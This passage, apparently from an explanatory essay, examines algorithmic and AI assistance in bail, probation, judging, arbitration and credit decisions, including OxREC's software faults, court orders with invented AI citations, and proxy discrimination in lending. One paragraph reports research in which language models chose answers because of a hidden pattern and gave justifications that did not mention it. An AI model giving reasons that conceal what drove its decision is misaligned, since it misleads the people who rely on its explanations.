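| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
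| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Recommendations of cash bail that matched the decision | 43.3% | 51.6% |

The judge agreed with the PSA somewhat more often after seeing it, but required cash bail about as often as before. He rejected almost half of the cash bail recommendations he saw. These results show little sign of strong automation bias.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the PSA had made the decisions. No defendants in the trial had their cases decided that way, so they calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. The PSA alone would have required unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge, especially from non-white defendants, and there was generally no significant difference in false negatives. (An open language model that received the same facts was also harsher than the judge.)

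This result is partly due to how often the PSA recommended cash bail. About 5% of defendants in the data committed a violent crime. If that is close to the true rate, then even with perfect predictions, a rule that requires cash bail from 36% of defendants would require it unnecessarily from at least 31% of all defendants. The trial is therefore evidence against Dane County's second formula at least as much as against the scores, and the county could raise the risk threshold for recommending cash bail. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the trial's data to look for new rules that have a high probability of outperforming the current ones.

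Whether the judge or the PSA does better also depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge clearly did better if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. For violent crime, he did better even if an unnecessary bail is only 0.35 times as bad as a wrong release. The evidence is inconclusive for someone who thinks one violent crime is worse than ten unnecessary bails. The researchers tested ratios from 0.01 to 100, and the PSA did not clearly do better at any of them.

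They also found that showing the PSA to the judge would be worthwhile only when several scores were high and the violence flag was on. Even then, the estimated share of wrong decisions about new crime fell by just one percentage point.

Interim results from one county can't show how judges elsewhere would respond. The trial may also have affected the judge's behaviour, since a judge who sees scores in only half his cases may use them differently from one who sees them in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* uses simulated judges and the Dane County data to study how such biases could change the estimated effect.

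### When judges depart from a score

Judges vary a lot in how well they override recommendations. In 2023 Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang published a study of bail decisions in which judges could reject an algorithm's recommendation. When they rejected it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% beat the algorithm, and seemed to make better use of information it didn't have and to react less to dramatic events.

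This finding is much less favorable to judges than the Dane County results, but both can be true. Dane County's recommendation formula was cautious, which left room for a judge to improve on it, and the trial there covered far fewer decision-makers. A court that wants to know whether overrides help would have to measure the results of its own judges' overrides.

Overrides can also bring back unequal treatment. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider risk scores and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Alex Albright found that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores, a disparity that an audit of the scores alone would have missed.

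Judges who depart from a risk score aren't always making a mistake. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that when Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. Many judges think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime. A researcher who counts only reoffending will record that leniency as an error, even though the judge was deciding what sentence the defendant deserved.

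### OxREC's swapped formulas

Staff at the Dutch probation service had to use a tool called OxREC for every report advising prosecutors and judges. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security found in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (February 2026) that the service had never used the tool correctly. State Secretary Van Bruggen confirmed to parliament in March that the service began using it in 2018 (Struijs and Van Bruggen (2026), *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*).

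Researchers at Oxford University built OxREC from the records of 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. When they tested it on 15,401 Dutch people, it greatly overestimated their risk of reoffending. The researchers scaled down everyone's result by the same factor but kept the Swedish weights. The tool was also worse at distinguishing reoffenders from non-reoffenders in the Netherlands. A randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 68% of the time, compared with 75% in Sweden and the 50% expected by chance.

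The probation service then added three software faults of its own:

1. It swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners. This made the estimated risk too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else.
2. It treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners. For them the first two faults cancelled out, because the swap gave them the prisoners' formula after all.
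3. It used a weight of 0.512 for drug problems when estimating general reoffending, instead of 0.571.

In the type of model OxREC uses, a weight of 0.571 multiplies a person's rate of reoffending by e^0.571, or about 1.77, while the wrong weight multiplies it by about 1.67. If someone's two-year risk would otherwise be 30%, the correct weight raises it to about 47% and the wrong one to about 45%, so the swapped formulas probably did more damage than the wrong weight.

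The service also left out two factors that the original tool used: severe mental illness, such as psychosis, and migration background. The software assumed that nobody had a severe mental illness, so people who did got a score that was too low. The service removed migration background to avoid discrimination, and gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for migrants because that was the share of the Swedish prisoners who had a migration background. Nobody recalculated all the other weights, which is the proper way to remove a factor.

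To measure the combined effect, the inspectorate ran the correct and faulty versions on all of the roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of answers:

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, a risk above 50% counts as high and one between 30% and 50% as medium. If the faults lowered a prisoner's correct result of 52% by five points, about the average underestimate, the prisoner would be rated medium instead of high.

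The figure of 21% wrong categories comes from a simulation that gave every combination equal weight, including some that hardly ever occur, so it does not measure the share of real reports that were wrong. "Correct" means only that the result matches the intended formula, which can itself be wrong about the person. The inspectorate did not examine how the faults affected the service's advice or any sentence, though it found references to OxREC in 97 published judgments.

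### Why nobody noticed

The service used OxREC about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. A member of staff made the final assessment each time, and it matched OxREC's in 78% of cases. This could be a sign of automation bias, but agreement alone can't prove it, because high agreement can also occur without the tool's influence. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations 70% of the time in cases where he hadn't seen them.

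The way the service presented the tool is stronger evidence. Staff heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. The podcast also suggested that staff whose assessment was one category higher than OxREC's could check whether its percentage was only a point or two below the boundary, and adjust their judgement accordingly. Staff saw OxREC's result immediately before entering their final assessment, which encourages *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Anyone who disagreed with the result had to give reasons. Some of the five staff members the inspectorate interviewed said that OxREC counted as much as their own view, or that it sometimes decided doubtful cases.

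Staff also had little chance of spotting the faults, because the software didn't show them how much each answer had contributed. A prisoner's score that was six points too low would have looked like any other. But the correct formulas were public, so a programmer could have found the swap by calculating a few invented cases by hand and comparing the results with the software's. Asking staff for their own assessment before showing them the score would better measure the score's influence, although it wouldn't have revealed the swap.

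Even if the software worked correctly, it could still discriminate. OxREC uses income and a neighbourhood score, which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers likely proxies for race or nationality. Their use is lawful only under strict conditions, including evidence that they make the tool substantially better. The service defended the neighbourhood score by saying it changes results by only 0–2% on average. This defence is weak, because a score that changes results so little can hardly make the tool substantially better.

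The inspectorate told the service about its first findings in July 2025, and the service began work on the software. The service announced a pause in its use of OxREC only after the report came out, as ANP's *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V* describes, and plans to resume once it has made the improvements. According to Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026), the inspectorate will check progress every six months.

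Whether the EU AI Act covers OxREC is disputed. The service argued that OxREC isn't AI because it doesn't keep learning from new cases. The inspectorate replied that a system doesn't have to keep learning to count as AI under the Act, and classed OxREC as high-risk. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses the case to examine where traditional statistics ends and AI begins. If the inspectorate is right, the service has until 2 August 2030 to meet most of the high-risk requirements, because OxREC was already in use. European privacy law already required the service to assess the risks of profiling people in this way, and it hadn't done so.

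## Language models in judges' work

Unlike OxREC, which gives probation staff a percentage and a category, a language model gives a judge text, such as a list of earlier cases, a summary of the evidence or a draft order. This makes it useful for far more of the job than a risk score, but also makes it harder to distinguish help with writing from help with deciding.

### What judges use them for

The best figures come from American federal courts. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, sent a survey to a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. More than 60% of these judges had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one every week or every day. They used tools built into legal databases, such as Westlaw's, more than general chatbots. The judges also said which tasks they used AI for:

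| Task | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases, such as orders | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last row represents two judges. The questionnaire didn't define "make decisions", so they may have meant anything from ruling on a motion to scheduling a hearing.

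The true figures could be higher. Fifteen judges said they didn't use AI in their work, though they had earlier reported using one of the listed tools. Some didn't know whether their staff used it.

Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) adds jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings to the list of uses. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

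A few judges have asked chatbots about points that could affect the outcome of a case. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", a word in an insurance policy. In a Washington, D.C. case about a dog in a hot car, a dissenting judge asked ChatGPT whether the heat was likely to have harmed the dog. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reports that ChatGPT's answer matched the judge's own common sense, and that the majority responded by entering the facts of an earlier case into ChatGPT. The judges used the chatbot as a proxy for common knowledge but decided the case themselves.

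Datzov (2024) claims in *AI Jurisprudence* that many courts around the world have adopted their first automated adjudicators. That term could cover anything from software that calculates a fixed penalty to a language model that proposes a verdict, so the claim is weak evidence that language models are deciding cases.

### The orders that Neals and Wingate withdrew

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders that contained invented material. Both later confirmed that their staff had used language models.

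| | Julien Neals, New Jersey | Henry Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| The order | Let a securities lawsuit against the company CorMedix go ahead | Paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools |
| Date issued | 30 June | 20 July |
| Use of AI | An intern did legal research with ChatGPT | A law clerk drafted with Perplexity |
| Who objected | A defence lawyer, on 22 July | The state's lawyers, two days later |
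| Corrected version | Late August, with the same outcome | 23 July |

Judge Neals's order contained made-up case quotations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* also lists misquoted state law, references to people who weren't in the case, and fake quotes attributed to defendants among the errors in the two orders. Language models make such errors because they learn to produce likely text, and a quotation followed by a case name is very likely in a legal opinion, whether or not the quotation is real.

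In letters to the head of the federal courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) gave similar accounts of what went wrong. Drafts in their chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but these early drafts went onto the public record without that review. Neals had already banned generative AI for legal research and drafting, but only orally, and the intern broke the ban. Neither judge explained how an unreviewed draft came to be published. Publishing without review was the most serious failure, because normal review would probably have caught a quotation that didn't exist.

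In the end the litigants' lawyers caught the errors. Someone without a lawyer would have been much less likely to.

Neals has since put his ban in writing and strengthened his review process. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case to the final draft. The printed copies are a good check against invented cases, because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist. They won't reveal a misquoted statute or the name of someone who isn't involved in the lawsuit, so the second clerk also has to compare the draft with the statute and the case file. Neals acknowledges a limit to his ban, which is that ordinary research tools now include AI that users can't avoid. His own citation checker uses it.

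The two judges also removed the faulty orders from public view. Magnolia Tribune reports that Wingate backdated his replacement order as if it were the original, while Wingate says the court's record shows the replacement accurately. Removing a faulty order keeps people from relying on it but makes the mistake harder to study. The courts could have kept each faulty order available alongside its replacement, with a clear warning on the faulty one.

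### What court policies allow

The federal courts issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, after the two judges' orders and before their letters. It allows judges and staff to use and experiment with AI, and suggests that they consider whether to disclose that use. It leaves individual judges to set their own rules. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, a third of judges permitted AI in their chambers, 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it and 24% had no official policy. Almost half said the court administration hadn't offered them training.

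Senator Chuck Grassley, whose questions prompted the judges' letters, wants formal rules for all federal courts. He argues that a judge can't blame an intern for a bad order any more than a lawyer can blame a paralegal for a bad brief. Bloomberg Law's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that some judges and law professors thought Neals's ban was the wrong response because courts have more to gain from using the technology. Requiring staff to verify every quotation seems more useful than a ban, since it also catches human mistakes and doesn't depend on anyone admitting they used a chatbot.

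Other countries have central policies. Guidance for judges in England and Wales advises against using chatbots for legal research, the most common use among American judges, but accepts them for summaries. Brazil's National Council of Justice has regulated generative AI for the whole judiciary, with help from a working group that included a co-author of Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2026). The rules let judges use language models as assistants but not as independent decision-makers. In the EU, the AI Act lists the administration of justice as a high-risk area.

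### Posner and Saran's experiments

In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case. The researchers varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with an earlier case. The defendant's character was irrelevant to the legal issue, so a judge who strictly followed the law would have treated both defendants alike.

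How often the judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by about 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The earlier case had no detectable effect on their decisions.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an appeal that human judges had also decided. The materials included facts, briefs and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, the opposite of the pattern in the judges' decisions. The researchers tried different prompts but could not make it decide more like a human judge.

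They later tested GPT-5 on a different case, which 61 federal judges had already decided. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, it concerned a passenger injured in a car accident while getting a lift from a friend. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. A rule might apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a standard might apply the law of the state most closely connected to the dispute, which leaves more to the judge. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, and the judges did so only about half the time. The main finding therefore held with a newer model, although this wasn't an exact repeat because the case was different.

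These results don't show that a language model would be a better judge. Posner and Saran point out that law students in the war-crimes experiment made decisions much like GPT-4o's, and most people wouldn't consider students qualified to be judges. An article quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the judges' sympathy could reflect either fallibility or wisdom.

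Whether sympathy for a defendant should influence a judge depends partly on the decision. It shouldn't affect how the judge interprets a statute, but it can properly affect the sentence. The models also received a file in which the facts were already settled, whereas a trial judge often has to work out what happened, including which witnesses to believe, before applying the law.

Irrelevant details can also sway language models. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including versions of ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5. A person's prestige influenced the models less than it influences people, but they showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to see someone as morally better because she has been wronged. A judge who relied on them to keep sympathy out of a decision could therefore give sympathy more influence.

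### The AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court, in which the parties agree to accept the decision, or award, of someone they both trust. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025, and it is probably the nearest thing to delegated judgement in use by an established legal institution. It handles low-value construction disputes between two parties, without live witnesses, and only if both agree. The AAA's *AI Arbitrator* describes roughly these steps:

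1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties correct any mistakes.
2. The AI writes a summary of the whole case with a timeline and a list of key issues, and the parties comment on it.
3. A human arbitrator reviews the summaries and comments.
4. The AI analyses each key issue, and the arbitrator gives it feedback.
5. The AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues.

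The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards. It insists that a human arbitrator always decides the case, and formally she does, but she starts with a finished analysis and a proposed result, which creates a clear risk of automation bias. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, published in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, one lawyer warns that the arbitrator could become a "passive endorser". The lawyer also worries that past awards contain human biases, which the system could repeat.

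The parties' checks come too early to help much with this. They can correct a wrong date in a summary, but they never see the AI's legal analysis or draft award. If the AI misreads a contract clause, only the arbitrator can catch the error. Some American courts already publish tentative rulings for the parties to challenge. The AAA could let parties challenge its drafts in the same way, though this would take up some of the time the system is meant to save.

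There are hardly any results yet. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system hadn't issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA's claims that it is 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper must therefore have come from tests or projections, at least at first. The speed claim is also hard to reconcile with another AAA figure, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a reduction of 40–50%.

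The AAA is more cautious than some competitors. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, advertise a fully automated arbitrator for $10,000 a case and claim it already performs as well as humans. They are selling the product, so the claim needs independent testing.

Courts are starting to decide how much help from AI is too much. In LaPaglia v. Valve, an American court has to consider whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced his role. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court has already set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. The article also raises the question of how anyone would detect overreliance in an award that contained no invented cases.

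### Why the output is hard to check

Invented citations are the easiest problem to catch, though they can be very common. One judge in the federal survey described a clerk who, after finishing a memo, asked an AI tool out of curiosity to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake. Tools connected to a legal database can reduce this problem, but they can still misstate what a real case decided, and readers have to check the case itself to catch the error.

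A well-written ruling can hide weak legal reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on a qualifying exam for Poland's public-procurement appeal chamber. The best models wrote rulings that could look professional to a non-expert. Across all the models, factual accuracy averaged 72%, but accuracy in legal reasoning was below 40%. Newer models would probably do better, which would also make their remaining mistakes harder to spot.

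Answers can also change with the wording of the question, or between runs of the same question. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) criticises asking models what legal texts mean, partly because the results change so easily. A judge can test for this by asking the same question several times in different words. If the answers conflict, she shouldn't rely on any of them, but agreement doesn't prove that they are right. Persuasive arguments could also shift an answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines this by giving a model the facts of a case and arguments written by another model.

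The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and justified it with explanations that didn't mention the pattern. A model could likewise decide a case because of an irrelevant detail and still produce a plausible legal argument for the result.

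Human judges aren't clearly better than language models at disclosing what influenced their decisions. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, judges discussed precedent and policy in their written reasons and never mentioned the defendant's character, even though it had strongly affected their decisions. An appeal court can still check whether written reasons support a result, whether a person or a model wrote them, but the reasons are poor evidence that nothing improper influenced the result.

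In hard cases, there may be no agreed answer to check a model's answer against. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 40 models with 16 US Supreme Court justices on 1,749 cases. Some models were near the ideological centre, while some small ones were more liberal than Ketanji Brown Jackson, one of the court's liberal justices. A court that used a model for such cases would in effect be choosing a political outlook.

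Language models and judges can also disagree about cases that aren't political. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* describes a mock trial, based on a real case, in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok acted as the jury. All three acquitted the teenager on the grounds that he had been present but hadn't clearly shared the criminal intent. In the real case, the judge quickly convicted him and an appeal court upheld the conviction. Doubting his intent was reasonable, and there is no known correct verdict that would settle whether the chatbots or the courts were right.

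### Access to justice and the right to a person's judgement

Many people with a good legal claim never pursue it because it costs too much. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who was then running the American Arbitration Association, defended new technology on these grounds. Suppose a contractor owes a plumber $8,000, and the plumber would have to pay $6,000 for arbitration herself. She would keep $2,000 after winning. If AI cut the cost by 40%, to $3,600, she would keep $4,400. Without the option of an AI-drafted award, she may not bring the claim at all.

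Consistent rulings in similar disputes could also help people predict the result and settle without paying for a hearing. But if a system consistently misreads a common contract clause, everyone who relies on that clause loses, whereas an individual arbitrator's mistakes affect fewer people.

Hasday (2025) argues in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* that people may not accept cheap decisions that are more often wrong, but that the case for robot judges would be stronger if they made fewer mistakes than human judges. Some people would object even then. One Polish judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* said that what AI "must never do is decide for us". On this view, a litigant's case should be decided by someone who can understand what losing would mean to her and who has to answer for the result.

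This objection is strongest in criminal cases, where the state can imprison a defendant who never agreed to the procedure. It is much weaker when two companies choose a cheap way to settle an unpaid bill. The case of a plumber who signs a contractor's standard terms falls in between, because she may have agreed to AI arbitration without noticing. Asking for her consent again once a dispute arises would protect her better.

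A human signature satisfies the objection only if the signer has judged the case. The AAA could test this as researchers tested the PSA in Dane County, by showing arbitrators the AI's draft in a random sample of cases. If arbitrators who don't see the draft often reach a different result from it, but those who see it rarely do, the AI is making many of the decisions.

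## Credit decisions by banks

A bank's credit model estimates how likely an applicant is to default, or fail to repay. Most applicants see only the resulting refusal, credit limit or interest rate. These models are implicit ethical agents. Their designers train them to predict repayment without using characteristics such as sex and race.

### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card, in August 2019. Goldman Sachs decided who got the card and on what terms. That November, the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Pixel Envy's *New York Department of Financial Services Finds Goldman Sachs Did Not Violate* recounts a similar complaint by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Within days the bank raised both wives' limits to match their husbands'.

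The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Apple Card for two kinds of discrimination and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). *Disparate treatment* is the intentional use of a characteristic such as sex. *Disparate impact* occurs when a policy that looks neutral leads to worse outcomes for a protected group.

The regulator read several thousand pages of records and interviewed people who had complained. It also used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to analyse data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the regulator found no evidence of either kind of discrimination. Spouses who shared their finances typically had different credit records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

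This finding is limited because the regression holds credit history constant. If wives are less often named on mortgages, they will tend to get lower credit limits, but the regression will not count that as a difference between the sexes. The regulator acknowledged that lawful factors such as income and credit history can carry past discrimination into present scores.

The regulator criticised how Goldman Sachs dealt with customers. The bank could explain each disputed decision to the regulator, but it had left customers confused and had originally made them wait six months before they could appeal their credit limits. Federal law required the bank to give reasons only to people it refused credit.

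### From an application to a credit limit

Developers build a credit model much as they build a court risk score, but from the records of past borrowers. In one common type, a formula converts the applicant's total into a probability of default. An invented model for credit cards might use three facts:

total = −4 + 0.9 × (missed payments in the past year) + 2 × (share of available credit in use) − 0.1 × (years of credit history)

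probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

| | Ben | Ana | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of credit in use | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Years of credit history | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | −5.3 | −3.5 | −2.6 |
| Probability of default | 0.5% | 2.9% | 6.9% |
| Result | $20,000 limit | $5,000 limit | Refused |

The bank needs a cut-off, a probability of default above which it refuses to lend. If it earns $100 from a customer who repays and loses $1,900 when one defaults, it breaks even at 5%. Tom's probability is higher, so the bank refuses him. This calculation leaves out the harm that the refusal does to Tom.

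In this example, a second rule sets the credit limit at $20,000 for a probability of default below 1%, $5,000 between 1% and 3%, and $1,000 between 3% and 5%. Real lenders also consider whether the applicant's income is high enough.

A low credit limit at one bank can make a customer look riskier to another. Suppose Ana's only card has a $1,000 limit. She spends $500 a month on it and always pays the full bill, but the model counts this as using half her credit. If her limit were $5,000, the same spending would use 10% of it, and the model's estimate of her probability of default would fall to 1.3%.

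### Discrimination through a proxy

A model that never sees an applicant's sex can still treat women and men differently if it uses a factor that acts as a proxy for sex. Suppose a bank's model considers whether the applicant has had a career break in the past five years. In this invented example, most of the women with a break were looking after children, while most of the men had lost their jobs:

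| | People | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a career break | 300 | 12 (4%) |
| Men with a career break | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Everyone with a career break | 400 | 32 (8%) |
| Women without one | 700 | 28 (4%) |
| Men without one | 900 | 36 (4%) |

The model can't distinguish the first two rows, so it assigns a risk of 8% to everyone with a career break. With a cut-off of 5%, the bank refuses 30% of the women and 10% of the men. The women it refuses would have repaid as reliably as the people it accepts.

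To solve this, the bank needs another fact that separates a parent who has gone back to work from someone who can't find a job. It can't add the applicant's sex to the model, because American law prohibits lenders from considering it.

Other factors predict default but still put some groups at a disadvantage. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) finds that credit scores, income and down payments are a particularly large obstacle for minority applicants in the United States. Accounting for these and other factors removed about half of the gap in refusals. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* attributes most of the gap to observable risk factors, leaving one or two percentage points. The studies disagree about how much of the gap could be due to discrimination by lenders, but in both, criteria that don't mention race account for a large part of it.

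An accurate prediction can also result from earlier discrimination. In 2012 Wells Fargo settled with the federal government after an investigation found that it had steered Black and Latino borrowers into subprime mortgages while offering better loans to similar white borrowers. The New York State Department of Financial Services points out that people with subprime loans are more likely to default than similar people with better loans. The steering could therefore damage a borrower's credit record, which later models would use to predict whether that borrower would repay.

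### Looking for a less discriminatory model

The bank in the example could replace the question about career breaks with one about whether the applicant has been back at work for at least a year. Suppose this gives the following results:

| | Career-break model | Back-at-work model |
|---|---|---|
| Women refused | 300 (30%) | 60 (6%) |
| Men refused | 100 (10%) | 70 (7%) |
| Defaults among people approved | 64 of 1,600 (4.0%) | 76 of 1,870 (4.1%) |

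The new model is much fairer to women. The bank also earns slightly more with it, $35,000 instead of $32,000, because it lends to more people who repay. These figures assume that the bank gains $100 from each good customer and loses $1,900 on each default.

Real lenders can automate this search. Software trains many versions of a model with different factors and weights, then compares their accuracy and the gap between groups. It can also include the gap in what the model tries to minimise:

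prediction error + λ × gap between groups

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. A higher λ puts more weight on reducing the gap, even if the model becomes somewhat less accurate. The lender then has to test the best versions on new data, because a small gap in the old data may be luck.

In 2024 Emily Black and colleagues argued that lenders should have to search for less discriminatory models, because many different models usually predict about equally well. A lender that has tried only one model can't know that the gap it produces between groups is unavoidable.

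Lenders searching for a less discriminatory model often don't know applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses, which produces errors. Some lawyers also think that choosing a model for its effect on racial groups is itself disparate treatment, even if the finished model doesn't use race as an input.

People can also disagree about what counts as "similar accuracy". The law firm Relman Colfax monitored the online lender Upstart under an agreement with civil-rights groups. It found a less discriminatory alternative to Upstart's model, but by its final report in 2024 the firm and Upstart still disagreed about whether the alternative performed well enough.

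### Applicants who leave no repayment record

The back-at-work model approves 270 people whom the career-break model refuses. If the bank has used the career-break model for years, it has no repayment records for people like them, so it could keep refusing women who would repay their loans and never find out. Courts have the same problem, because they can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

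The bank could assume that refused applicants would repay like approved ones with similar records, but it has approved nobody with a career break. It could buy data on how they repaid other lenders, but that leaves out anyone whom every lender refused. The most reliable method is to approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Lending to 50 of them would cost the bank about $5,000 if one in ten defaulted, but it would need a much larger sample to distinguish a default rate of 4% from one of 8%.

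Credit files have gaps too. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans, often don't report repayments, but unpaid loans frequently show up in credit files. Failing to repay can therefore damage a customer's record, while repaying often doesn't improve it.

Goldman Sachs tried to fill some of these gaps for the Apple Card. It let applicants with little or no credit history, whom it would otherwise have refused, share their past purchases of Apple devices. Those it approved got a credit limit of at most $2,500. Applicants risked little, since the worst result was the refusal they would have received anyway. The bank ended the programme after concluding that the data didn't improve its predictions.

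### Earnest's student loans

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student-loan company Earnest. She alleged that its model for refinancing loans used the "cohort default rate", the rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. According to her office, this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

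The default rate among people from an applicant's college works much like the career break. A graduate who has never missed a payment can lose points because others from her college have. The rate may help predict default on average, but a lender needs it less when it can already see her own repayments.

The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, had not tested its models for disparate impact, and had given some people inaccurate reasons for refusing them. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for unfair outcomes. No court decided whether the allegations were true.

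### The American dispute over disparate impact

State cases like this one matter more now that the federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact in lending. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, published a change to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. From 21 July 2026, the new rule expressly eliminates the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency will no longer use statistical analysis of disparate impact under the Act.

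Unless a court has suspended the rule, Regulation B no longer contains an effects test as of late 2026. Courts could still read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself differently, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes their likely view as unclear. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. States can enforce their own laws as well. Intentional discrimination remains illegal everywhere, including deliberately using a neutral factor as a stand-in for race.

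The CFPB bases its case on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" characteristics such as race and sex. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) explains that the agency doesn't read those words as referring to an action's effects. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026), the agency also points out that the Supreme Court has not accepted disparate-impact claims under every anti-discrimination law. Supporters of the change also worry that lenders who fear liability for unequal results will adjust decisions by race to make the results look more equal.

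The National Consumer Law Center objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the rule severely weakens the agency's enforcement of a landmark civil-rights law. Defenders of the effects test point out that congressional committees endorsed it in the 1970s and that regulators relied on it for decades. They also argue that a model has no intentions, so if the law covers only intentional discrimination, the career-break model is legal no matter how many reliable women it refuses.

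The CFPB's reading of the text is serious, and the courts may accept it. But the worry about adjusting decisions by race is weak when another model is fairer and predicts about as well, since the lender can switch to it without treating any applicant differently because of race. The worry is stronger when narrowing the gap would require a clearly less accurate model. The new rule removes a federal incentive for lenders to find out whether a fairer model with similar accuracy exists.

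### When a score counts as the decision

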